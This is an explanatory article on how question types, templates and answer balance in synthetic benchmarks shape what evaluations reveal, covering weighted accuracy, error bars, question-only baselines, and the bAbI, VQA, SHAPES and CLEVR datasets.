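# Question types and templates in synthetic benchmarks: what they let an evaluation reveal about model weaknesses

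## What question types, templates and balance are

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers put to an AI model to find out what it can do. In a synthetic benchmark, a program or a model produces both the questions and the correct answers, so nobody has to collect them one by one from people. Researchers have built such tests since the mid-2010s, at first for small text puzzles and questions about pictures, and later for the language models behind today's chatbots. The designer can closely control what kinds of question the test contains, how many there are of each, and how often each answer is the right one. If the designer makes these choices badly, a model can lose an ability entirely with little change in its score.

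### A test about boxes

Suppose a program fills an imaginary box with five objects, each a ball, a cube or a cone in one of eight colours, and writes out the contents: "The box holds a red ball, a blue cube, a red ball, a green cone and a blue ball." It then takes this pattern:

How many {COLOUR} {SHAPE}s are in the box?

The pattern is a template, a fixed question with slots that a program fills with values. Here the slots are the two places in braces. Filling both gives an instance, meaning one finished question. Three instances for this box:

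- "How many red balls are in the box?" Answer: 2.
- "How many blue cubes are in the box?" Answer: 1.
- "How many green balls are in the box?" Answer: 0.

The program works out each answer from its own list of the five objects. It removes those of the wrong colour, then those of the wrong shape, and counts the rest. The same steps work for any colour and shape, so a million questions take hardly more effort than ten.

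Slots can also hold words in a plain sentence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that label text as positive or negative. It filled the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." with every combination of words from three lists, one for each slot. Instead of filling a template, a developer can have a language model write the text. In their developer guide, *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) start from a combination such as vegan, Italian and multi-step, and have a model turn it into a request for a dairy-free lasagna that the cook can prepare the day before.

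A question type is a category of questions that ask for the same kind of thing, such as counting. The box test could have two more types: existence ("Is there a green cone in the box?") and comparison ("Are there more red balls than blue cubes?"). A type may have many templates. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) used eight for counting alone.

### What the designer sets

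Type balance is the share of questions that belongs to each type. Say the box test has 1,000 questions: 500 on existence, 480 on counting and 20 on comparison.

Answer balance is how evenly the correct answers are spread within one type or template, and it is easy to get wrong. Eight colours and three shapes make 24 possible counting questions about the box above, and 20 of them have the answer 0, because five objects can cover at most five of the 24 combinations. A program that picked colours and shapes at random would therefore produce a counting test on which a model could score about 80% by always answering "0". Real test sets have milder imbalances. "Two" is the answer to over 35% of Kafle and Kanan's counting questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is also the answer to more than half of the counting questions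 in VSI-Bench, a template-based test of spatial reasoning about video.

The designer also sets how often each value goes into each slot. A lopsided choice can bias a test even when the answers look balanced. CV-Bench, another template-based test, has questions about which of two objects is closer. Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase in none of 42. The range of the values matters too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest without calculators. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a test with only such numbers would not predict how a model does on larger ones.

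These settings interfere with one another. To get rid of the surplus zeros, the box program has to throw away most questions about absent objects, and then it no longer picks colours and shapes evenly for a given box. (The designers of CLEVR (2016), a large set of generated questions about computer-drawn scenes, accepted that trade and discarded questions until the answers came out roughly even.)

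Answering "0" every time is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer without the ability that the question should test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) stress in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that such rules do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. To look for shortcuts, researchers run a question-only baseline, in which a model answers without the image or passage. Its score measures how much the question alone gives away. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, includes such a run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without the images and videos, the model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, which looks much more like lucky guessing than a dependable cue.

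### The overall score is a weighted sum

Most benchmarks report simple accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Split by type, it is

$$A = \sum_t w_t\,a_t$$

where $w_t$ is the share of the questions that belong to type $t$ and $a_t$ is the model's accuracy on that type. (The model gets $n_t a_t$ questions of type $t$ right. Add these up, divide by the total $N$, and each $n_t/N$ is a $w_t$.) A type's share is thus also its pull on the score. Kafle and Kanan give an example from a large set of human-written questions about photographs. Raising accuracy on the "Is" and "Are" questions by 15% adds over 5% to overall accuracy, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly adds only 4.1%.

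Suppose a model scores 80% on each of the three question types in the box test, but its next version loses the ability to compare, so its accuracy on the 20 comparison questions falls to 0%. Those questions make up 2% of the test, so the overall score drops by 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points, from 80.0% to 78.4%.

Would anybody notice? The standard error of an accuracy, which measures how far the score would typically wander if one drew a fresh set of questions from the same source, is

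$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. The new score is well inside that interval. The second score also has its own error, so two such scores would have to differ by about 3.6 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. If the new version also improved by 3.3 points on counting, the total would not change.

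When both versions answer the same questions, Miller advises using a paired test, which takes the difference question by question and gives a more precise comparison. If the 16 lost comparison answers are the only ones that changed, the standard error of the difference is just 0.4 points, and the 1.6-point drop is clearly significant. But new versions tend to change answers throughout the benchmark. If 40 other answers go from wrong to right and another 40 from right to wrong, the standard error rises to 1.0 points and the same drop is no longer significant. Even when the paired test detects the drop, evaluators still have to look at each question type separately to learn where it happened.

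The same arithmetic holds for any other way of grouping questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies it to difficulty. When easy questions carry most of the weight, two models can get nearly equal scores even though they differ clearly on hard questions.

Designers don't have to weight question types by their number of questions. Kafle and Kanan's mean-per-type accuracy counts every type equally, and *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that reads documents, combines group averages with fixed weights, so adding pages to a group does not increase its influence. But changing the weights does not add information about a type that has only 20 questions.

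### How many questions a type needs

The formula for the standard error works for one type too, with $n$ now the number of questions of that type. It breaks down at the ends, though. A model that gets 0 out of 20 has a computed standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, therefore recommend other methods for small sets, among them the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that stays sensible at 0% and 100%. Here are both for the comparison type, with 20 questions and with 200:

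| Questions of the type | Correct | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 8.9 points | 58% to 92% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 (misleading) | 0% to 16% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 2.8 points | 74% to 85% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 (misleading) | 0% to 2% |

Twenty questions of one type are enough to reveal a total collapse on that type, provided someone checks that type's score separately. They are too few to distinguish 80% accuracy from 65%, but 200 questions are enough.

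Detecting smaller differences takes many more questions. In one of Miller's examples, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the smallest difference the test would reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten answers to each question, that falls to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, even assuming no randomness in the models' answers. Expert-written tests can rarely include that many questions in every category. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, with around 300 research-level problems in 23 categories, has fewer than three in some of them. A generator can produce the extra questions with almost no additional work.

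Instances of the same template may also add less information than their number suggests, because the standard error formula assumes independent questions and these are not independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of a template's instances right, 200 instances from ten templates carry only as much information as ten questions.

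The meaning of the error bar depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar ones). For benchmark accuracy on these 1,000 questions, the loss of 16 answers is uncertain only because the model might answer differently if asked again. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds further uncertainty. A synthetic benchmark's wider population is well defined, since it consists of every question the program could have written. An interval from the box test therefore doesn't apply to comparisons in wordings that its templates lack.

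### Existence, cause and frequency

An evaluator may need a test to show that a weakness exists, what causes it, or how often it will matter in use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network on AI measurement, tells evaluators to settle the purpose first because every later decision follows from it. This advice is particularly sound for synthetic tests because each purpose needs a different set of questions.

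The easiest thing to show about a weakness is that it exists. This requires enough questions of the right type with correct answers, and the proportions of the rest of the test hardly matter. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran their negation template on Google's commercial sentiment model, it failed on 76.4% of the sentences. This shows that the model had trouble with negation, whatever share of customers' sentences contain it.

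To find the cause of a failure, an evaluation needs contrasting questions. A model that fails at "Are there more red balls than blue cubes?" may be unable to compare, or it may be miscounting the balls. To find out, the evaluation has to ask for the two counts separately, about the same boxes. Suppose the model counts correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets both counts right in 64% of cases, and if it guesses at random in the rest, it should score about 82% on comparison. Counting errors alone could then explain a comparison score near 82%. A score of 50% would suggest a problem with comparing, or perhaps with the wording. NAAIMES and Bean and colleagues both advise measuring the parts of an ability separately. In Bean and colleagues' review, 61.2% of the benchmarks target an ability made up of several others.

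How often a weakness will matter depends on what users ask, and a generator reflects that only if its designer supplies the information. Husain and Shankar state that a developer cannot learn from synthetic data how common a failure is in production. Where usage records exist, the developer can correct for this by keeping the weighted sum and changing the weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes taking each domain's accuracy from the benchmark and its weight from usage logs. If 30% of users' questions about boxes were comparisons, the collapse that lowered the test score by 1.6 points would lower accuracy across all their box questions by 24 points.

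Benchmark questions can differ widely from what users ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 synthetic questions for a university's question-answering system with 322 that students really asked. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8. The synthetic questions drew on 165 sources and the students' on 53. The academic calendar alone was the source for a quarter of the student questions that the system's documents could answer. Tests built from real material can also differ from actual use. *Trace2Eval* (2026) found that SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, covers a narrower mix of tasks and user roles than actual coding traffic.

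One set of questions can hardly serve all these purposes, because they require different questions. A set that matches the proportions of real use gives a good estimate of how satisfied users will be, but if comparisons make up 2% of use, the set needs 10,000 questions to include 200 comparisons. A set with equal numbers of each type would expose a weakness on comparisons with far fewer questions, but it would misstate the weakness's importance. The matched questions that isolate a cause are often ones no user would ask. Publishing the accuracy and number of questions for each type at least lets readers apply their own weights, which they can't do with the overall score alone.

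## 2015 and 2016: toy tasks and the hidden biases of visual question sets

In 2015, some researchers tested question-answering systems on short stories and questions generated by programs, while others used questions about photographs that they paid people online to write. Both kinds of test contained shortcuts, and researchers found many of them by hiding part of the input from a model and seeing how well it still did. These systems were networks trained for one set of questions, so their scores can't be used to judge today's models.

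### Twenty tasks from a simulated world

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) generated its stories with a program that works like an old text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms, pick things up, drop them and hand them to one another. The program records where everyone and everything is, so it can compute the answer to any question about them. A simple grammar turns the program's commands into sentences and varies the verbs, so "get" may appear as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". The whole vocabulary is about 150 words.

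The result, bAbI, has twenty tasks, each a question type with 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions. Task 1 requires a single fact ("Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary?"). Task 2 requires combining two facts. If John is in the playground and has picked up the football, the football is in the playground. Other tasks involve counting what somebody is holding or finding a route between rooms.

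Weston and colleagues borrowed from software testing the idea that each test should check one piece of behaviour. Questions in existing tests, such as school science exams, required so many abilities that nobody could tell from a wrong answer which one was missing. A system passed a bAbI task if it reached 95% accuracy, a threshold that Weston and colleagues call arbitrary.

An LSTM, a standard network of the time that reads text word by word, passed none of the twenty tasks. A memory network, which stores the story's sentences and looks up the relevant ones, passed seven, though it had the advantage of training data that also marked the sentences needed for each answer. With three modifications it passed sixteen, and the scores on individual tasks show what each modification did. The original network always looked up two sentences, and it scored 20% on task 3, which requires three facts.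 Letting the number vary raised that score to 100%. The original network also ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?" Adding three-word sequences to its input raised the score on the task with such questions from 69% to 100%.

Weston and colleagues were surprised that the network failed on yes/no questions. It scored about 50%, no better than guessing, because its scoring formula could not represent how a question, a fact and an answer were related. A nonlinear formula raised the score to 100%.

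Separate question types are meant to help in this way, but their names can mislead. The nonlinear formula also raised accuracy on the negation task from 71% to 100%, and on the task about uncertain statements ("John is either in the classroom or the playground") from 57% to 97%. Both tasks consist of yes/no questions, sometimes with "maybe" as a third answer, so the low scores had little to do with negation or uncertainty.

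The tasks also differ in story length, not just in the skill they test. According to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), stories average 6 sentences in task 1 and 51.9 in task 3. A model could score low on task 3 because it struggles to chain three facts, or because it struggles to find them in a story almost nine times as long. Weston and colleagues suggested moving the relevant facts closer to the question to separate these two causes.

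The four tasks that even the modified network failed were counting (85%), lists (91%), positions (65%) and routes (36%). With more training data, it passed lists (5,000 examples) and counting (10,000) but still failed positions and routes, so two of the four failures were due to too little training data.

Weston and colleagues claimed that a system which fails a task will probably fail on real problems of the same kind, but not that a system which passes can reason about real text. Researchers still use bAbI, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) repeats the warning that the benchmark's small vocabulary may limit how far results generalize.

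### Answering without the story

Three years later, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked how much of each bAbI task a model could do with half of the input missing. For the question-only baseline, they kept each question with its answer but scrambled the story. For a passage-only baseline, they kept each story with its answer but attached a random question. They used a newer kind of memory network for both, and for the full task. Here are their results beside those of Weston and colleagues, in per cent:

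| Task | LSTM, 2015 | Memory network, 2015 | Modified network, 2015 | Full input, 2018 | Question only, 2018 | Passage only, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One fact | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2. Two facts | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3. Three facts | 20 | 20 | 100 | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 4. Two-part relations | 61 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 59 |
| 5. Three-part relations | 70 | 83 | 98 | 99 | 34 | 31 |
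| 6. Yes/no | 48 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7. Counting | 49 | 68 | 85 | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 8. Lists | 45 | 77 | 91 | 97 | 34 | 79 |
| 9. Negation | 64 | 65 | 100 | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 10. Uncertainty | 44 | 59 | 98 | 98 | 44 | 47 |
| 11. Pronouns | 72 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 17 | 71 |
| 12. Two people at once | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 74 |
| 13. Pronouns for two people | 94 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 18 | 94 |
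| 14. Time | 27 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| 15. Deduction | 21 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16. Induction | 23 | 27 | 100 | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17. Positions | 51 | 54 | 65 | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 18. Sizes | 52 | 57 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 19. Routes | 8 | 0 | 36 | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20. Motives | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

On questions about size, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% when it also had the story. This is probably because most objects are about the same size in every story, so "Will the cupboard fit in the box?" nearly always has the same answer. On questions about motives, a model given only the story scored 100%.

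The passage-only scores also change how the 2015 results look. On tasks 11, 12 and 13, the LSTM had scored 72%, 74% and 94%, and the passage-only model scored 71%, 74% and 94%. The LSTM seems to have learned to pick a likely room from the story, almost regardless of whom the question was about, yet it came within one point of passing task 13.

Not every model uses a shortcut that exists in the data. The same LSTM scored 52% on sizes, though it could have scored far higher from the question alone. Equal scores for a full model and one given only part of the input don't always reveal a shortcut either. Kaushik and Lipton point out that their passage-only model did as well as their full model on tasks 3 and 16, but the likelier explanation is that the full model was poor. It did badly on both tasks, while the modified network of 2015 scored 100% on both.

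Kaushik and Lipton ran the same check on other reading tests. In the Children's Book Test, a program deletes a word from a sentence and the model has to restore it using the 20 sentences before. For missing verbs, a model scored 55.7% without those sentences and 52.5% with them. On SQuAD, where people wrote the questions, a model given only the question scored 4.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while the full model scored 79.1. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that datasets made by a program get less scrutiny, since someone can publish one without spending many hours reading it. SQuAD's format also matters, because the answer is a stretch of the passage and a model without the passage has very little information to work with.

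### What people asked about photographs

Questions written by people also had shortcuts. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. They told workers to ask questions that any human could answer but a smart robot probably could not. A network that received only the question still scored 50.4%, and adding the photograph raised this to 57.8%.

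The photograph helped much more on some question types than on others. On "What sport" questions, a simpler network scored 38% without the photograph and 81% with it. The network scored about 86% on "Is there" questions either way, and it did slightly worse on "How many" questions with the photograph than without. But "What sport" questions made up only 0.8% of the test, so that 43-point gain added just 0.35 points to the total score.

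A model can get 86% without looking at the picture partly because people rarely ask whether something is in a picture unless it is. Kafle and Kanan report that 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" had the answer "yes". The scoring rule inflated the figures further. Ten people answered each question, and an answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it, so both "yes" and "no" could count as correct on a disputed question. In their survey of the field, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), Kafle and Kanan calculate that always answering "yes" earned 71% on the yes/no questions, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them.

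The imbalance between question types also hid weaknesses. Kafle and Kanan calculated that on this dataset, a 15% improvement on "Is" and "Are" questions would raise overall accuracy by over 5%, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would raise it by 4.1%. The first figure implies that "Is" and "Are" questions made up about a third of the set. The second is the combined share of "Why" (1.2%) and "Where" (2.9%) questions, so it assumes a system that goes from 0% to 100% accuracy on them.

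No real system could have gained that much. Agrawal and colleagues found that even people who saw the photograph scored only 21.5% on "Why" questions and 43.6% on "Where" questions, because their answers rarely matched one another. Raising the simpler network to the human level on both types would have added about 0.7 points to its total, so a developer had almost no reason to work on them.

Kafle and Kanan also built two small synthetic tests from COCO's labels, which record what is in each photograph. They gave the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge questions such as "Is there a person in the picture?", half with the answer "yes" and half "no". The model had scored 83% on the VQA dataset's yes/no questions, but it scored 47% on these, slightly below chance. Kafle and Kanan blame the skewed training data, since recognizing a person is not hard.

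The other test changed only the wording of the question. The system named the sport correctly 86.4% of the time for "What sport are they playing?", 78% for "What are they playing?" and 33.6% for "What are they doing?" Part of the last drop may not reflect a weakness in the system, because "running" can be a sensible answer to what people are doing. The gap between the first two wordings is stronger evidence of a weakness.

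### One question, two pictures

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) explains why the distribution of answers has to be even for each question, $P(A \mid Q)$, as well as overall, $P(A)$. In the VQA dataset, "yes" was the answer to 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock", and "no" to 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". Even if half of all the answers were "yes" and half "no", a model could still guess from the opening words, because biases like these can cancel out in the total.

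Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, did this for yes/no questions about cartoon scenes from the same project as the photographs. On the original scenes, a question-only model scored 78.9% and their best model with the picture scored 79.2%, so the picture barely helped. Some of the cues came from the clip art itself, which had no rain, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no".

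Zhang and colleagues showed workers a scene with its question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible to flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. A model that ignores the picture must give the same answer to both scenes, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% if each answer is graded separately and zero if both must be right to earn a point.

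Scored in this way, the best model got 9.8% of the pairs right after training on the original scenes and 34.7% after training on the balanced ones. A rival design without a mechanism for focusing on the relevant objects went from 3.2% to 23.1%. Tossing a coin for each scene would get 25%. On the balanced test scored question by question, the same two models reached 74.7% and 71.0%, which sounds far more respectable. (Those figures include partial credit where people disagreed, and for the same reason the question-only model still got about 66%.)

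Workers can't rearrange the objects in a photograph, so for VQA 2.0, released in 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed them 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The challenge winner's score fell from 60.4% on the old questions to 54.2% on the new set, and a question-only model's fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. After training on the new set, the winner's score rose to 59.1%. Even after such training, another leading model answered correctly for both photographs in only 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 49.4%.

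A good deal of imbalance remained. The workers found no suitable partner photograph for 22% of the questions, usually because the object was too small in the original or because the exception was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. Highly predictable questions were therefore among the most likely to stay unbalanced. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph had the same answer as the original. "Yes" was still the most common answer, and a model given only the question scored 44.3% on the official test.

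Pairing also leaves the balance of question types roughly unchanged, since giving every question a second photograph doubles the number of "Why" questions along with every other type. A pair rules out only answers that ignore the picture. Kafle and Kanan describe how a system might answer a question about drapes by looking for a bed, because such questions tend to come with bedrooms. If one photograph shows a bedroom with drapes and its partner shows a kitchen without them, that system gets both right. This shortcut is less likely to work when the pair is a cartoon scene and a slightly edited copy than when it is two separate photographs.

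### Early template sets

A few researchers were already generating visual questions from templates. In *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, Malinowski and Fritz (2014) built DAQUAR from 1,449 photographs of rooms. It has eight templates, including "How many {color} {object} are in {image_id}?" and "Which images have {object} but do not have a {object}?" Five people wrote 12,468 of DAQUAR's questions, while Johnson and colleagues, who designed CLEVR, count only 420 synthetic ones.

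Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced SHAPES, a fully synthetic dataset, in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. They made it because many questions in the VQA dataset were too simple to test their proposed system, which assembles a new network for each question out of reusable parts. The pictures show coloured shapes, and all the questions are yes/no, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The new system did about as well as existing ones or slightly better on the VQA dataset, but beat them by up to 25 points on SHAPES. SHAPES revealed a strength that was barely visible on the VQA dataset, although it helped that the same people had designed both the system and the test.

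SHAPES pairs each of its 244 distinct questions with all 64 pictures, which makes 15,616 combinations. Kafle and Kanan call it completely balanced and free of bias for this reason. The pairing does balance the questions, since every picture comes with the same ones, but it doesn't guarantee balanced answers. One example Kafle and Kanan give from the set is "Is there a blue shape red?", and the answer is "no" for every picture.

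## CLEVR, 2016: questions generated from programs

SHAPES had only 244 distinct yes/no questions, which left little room for telling one weakness from another. CLEVR, which Johnson and colleagues released in December 2016, has 853,554 distinct questions about 100,000 computer-drawn pictures. Its name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Each question comes with a functional program, a machine-readable version made of basic operations. The generator runs the program to find the correct answer, and researchers can use the program to sort the questions by the steps they require.

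### From a scene to a question

The generator first makes a random scene of three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. A scene graph lists every object with its attributes and position, and records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then draws the scene. The generator keeps every object at least partly visible and leaves small gaps between objects so that it is clear which of two is further left. Because the attributes are random, a model can't guess them from general knowledge, as it could guess that a banana is yellow.

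Next, the generator picks one of 90 question families. Each family has one program template and, on average, four text templates that word the same question differently. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings for each family and had online workers rephrase them. The generator also swaps in synonyms, such as "ball" for "sphere".

*CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation for the generator's code, prints the template of a family that asks for an object's size. With the slot names spelled out, one of its six wordings is:

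What size is the {SIZE 2} {COLOUR 2} {MATERIAL 2} {SHAPE 2} {RELATION} the {SIZE} {COLOUR} {MATERIAL} {SHAPE}?

Any slot except the relation may be empty, and an empty shape slot becomes "thing". The first slot must be empty, because otherwise the generator could give away the answer by asking for the size of "the big thing left of the sphere".

Suppose a scene has these five objects, from left to right:

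1. a large green rubber cube
2. a small grey metal sphere
3. a small green metal cube
4. a large blue rubber cube
5. a large green rubber sphere

Filling five of the slots gives "What size is the green cube to the right of the metal sphere?" The same five values turn the program template into this program:

```
query_size(unique(filter_shape(cube, filter_color(green,
  relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere,
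    filter_material(metal, scene()))))))))
```

The generator runs it from the inside out:

| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| scene | Takes all the objects | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| filter_material(metal) | Keeps the metal ones | 2, 3 |
| filter_shape(sphere) | Keeps the spheres | 2 |
| unique | Checks that exactly one object is left | 2 |
| relate(right) | Takes everything to the right of it | 3, 4, 5 |
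| filter_color(green) | Keeps the green ones | 3, 5 |
| filter_shape(cube) | Keeps the cubes | 3 |
| unique | Checks that exactly one object is left | 3 |
| query_size | Looks up its size | small |

The outermost function determines the question type, so this is a size query. Its program is a chain, in which each function passes its result to the next. Other programs branch like a tree. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) works through one example, "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" One branch finds the cyan metal cylinders and another finds the yellow cubes. The program then merges the two sets, keeps the large objects and counts them. Eiter and colleagues gave their system these programs instead of the sentences, so none of its errors could come from misreading a question.

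Most ways of filling the slots produce bad questions. If object 4 were green, there would be two green cubes to the right of the metal sphere, and the question would have no single answer. Johnson and colleagues call such a question ill-posed. If object 1 were blue instead, the scene would have only one green cube, and a model could answer the question without finding the sphere. The question would then be degenerate, meaning it looks more complex than it is.

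Ill-posed questions are easy to generate by accident. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) generated 600 questions from new templates and CLEVR's scene graphs, and an audit flagged 138 of them. Questions about spatial relations were flagged most often, at 94 of 150. Of those 94, 70 referred to an object that wasn't unique and 24 had more than one correct answer.

A CLEVR template can have up to 19 slots, so trying every combination of values would take far too long. The generator instead uses a depth-first search, which follows one set of choices as far as it can before backing up to try another. It fills a few slots at a time and runs the unfinished program on the scene. If the scene has no sphere, the generator drops every question about something "to the right of the sphere" without filling the remaining slots.

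The last step is rejection sampling. For each family, the generator keeps a tally of the answers so far and throws away a new question if its answer is already too common. The aim is a roughly even spread of answers within every family, because questions from one family share their wording. (GQA later brought generated questions of this kind to real photographs.)

### What the labels revealed about the models

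Johnson and colleagues trained several systems of the time on CLEVR. The best, an attention model that can focus on one part of the picture, scored 68.5% overall. The other systems given the picture scored between 48% and 52%, and an LSTM given only the question scored 47%. People scored 93%.

The attention model was good at looking up attributes. Johnson and colleagues report accuracies of 81% for colour, 85% for shape, 87% for size and 88% for material. But when a question asked whether two objects had the same colour, shape, size or material, it and every other system scored about 50%, which is chance level. A model that read two sizes with 87% accuracy each and then compared them would get about 77% right, since it would also be right whenever it misread both. The failure was therefore in the comparison, because misread attributes can't explain so low a score.

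Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once is probably not the whole explanation. *DDRprog* (Suarez, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2018) lists a variant of the attention model with an added multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network. The variant scored 70.8% on comparing attributes, although it scored only 80.9% on looking them up, compared with 87.7% for the model without the perceptron.

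This weakness also visibly lowered the overall score, because attribute comparisons make up about 16% of CLEVR. Raising accuracy on them to the human level of 96% would have added about 7 points. On the VQA dataset, by contrast, reaching the human level on "Why" and "Where" questions would have added less than one point.

The programs also let Johnson and colleagues compare questions of the same type that differ in one respect. The attention model answered 93% of attribute queries correctly when the question located an object by its position ("left of the sphere"), but 78% when it located the object by a shared attribute ("the same size as the sphere"). Its accuracy was 92% on queries with two spatial relations in a chain ("left of the thing behind the sphere") and 74% on queries with one relation on each of two branches ("left of the sphere and behind the cube"). Johnson and colleagues attribute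 both gaps to poor short-term memory, since the harder questions require a model to keep one result while working out another. The gaps are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the two kinds of question in each comparison also differ in wording and in the functions they use.

In another experiment, all cubes in the training pictures were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The two shapes swapped colours in the test pictures, while spheres could have any colour in both sets. The attention model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, but its accuracy on the colour of spheres stayed about the same. The training pictures contained plenty of red objects and plenty of cubes, but the model had evidently learned that cubes aren't red. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from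 90% to 81%. Many later models with nearly perfect scores on standard CLEVR also did substantially worse after the swap, according to a survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025).

### Effective question size

Johnson and colleagues defined a question's size as the number of functions in its program. Accuracy on attribute queries hardly changed with size, because a model can often skip some of the steps in a long question and still get the right answer. The result surprised them, since one would expect questions with more steps to be harder.

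To measure this, they looked for the shortest version of each program that still gives the right answer for the given picture. They call this version the effective question. Their example is a scene with a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and its program has seven functions.

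CLEVR replaces a function's input with the whole scene and runs the shortened program, starting from the innermost function and working outwards. "The cylinder" may then refer to several objects, so the functions work on sets. For example, "behind" returns everything behind at least one object in the set.

- Without the search for a cylinder, "behind" applies to every object. The cylinder and the large cube are each behind something. The only cube among them is the large one, so the answer is still brown.
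- Removing the check that there is exactly one cylinder changes nothing.
- Without "behind", both cubes remain. Both are brown, so the answer is still brown.
- Without the search for a cube, all three objects remain, and they are brown and grey. This is no longer the right answer.

The effective question is therefore "What color is the cube?", which has four functions. The original question isn't degenerate, because the scene has two cubes and the part about the cylinder is needed to tell which one is meant. But a model that picks the wrong cube still gets the colour right. The question about the green cube in the five-object scene also shrinks, from nine functions to six. A model doesn't need to find the metal sphere, because only one of the two green cubes is to the right of any other object.

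Accuracy fell for every model as effective size increased. Long chains of reasoning were hard for the models, but many long questions didn't require them. Effective size depends on the picture as well as the question, so a designer can't test long reasoning just by writing longer templates.

Johnson and colleagues also used altered programs to look for a shortcut involving position. Suppose a question asks about the purple cube in front of a yellow sphere, and that cube is the only purple one in the lower half of the picture. A model could find it without looking at the sphere. To identify such questions, they changed "in front of" to mean "in the front half of the picture", did the same for the other relations, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. When they left out the questions whose answer stayed the same, the attention model did significantly worse on attribute queries. On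 existence questions, no model did better than always giving the most common answer. A question-only baseline can't detect this shortcut, because using it requires the picture.

### The biases that survived balancing

The question-only LSTM's accuracy is a measure of how well the balancing worked. The balancing worked almost perfectly for attribute queries and attribute comparisons. For example, the LSTM scored 13% on colour, where guessing among eight colours gets 12.5%. But it scored about 60% on existence questions, where guessing gets 50%, and 42% on counting questions.

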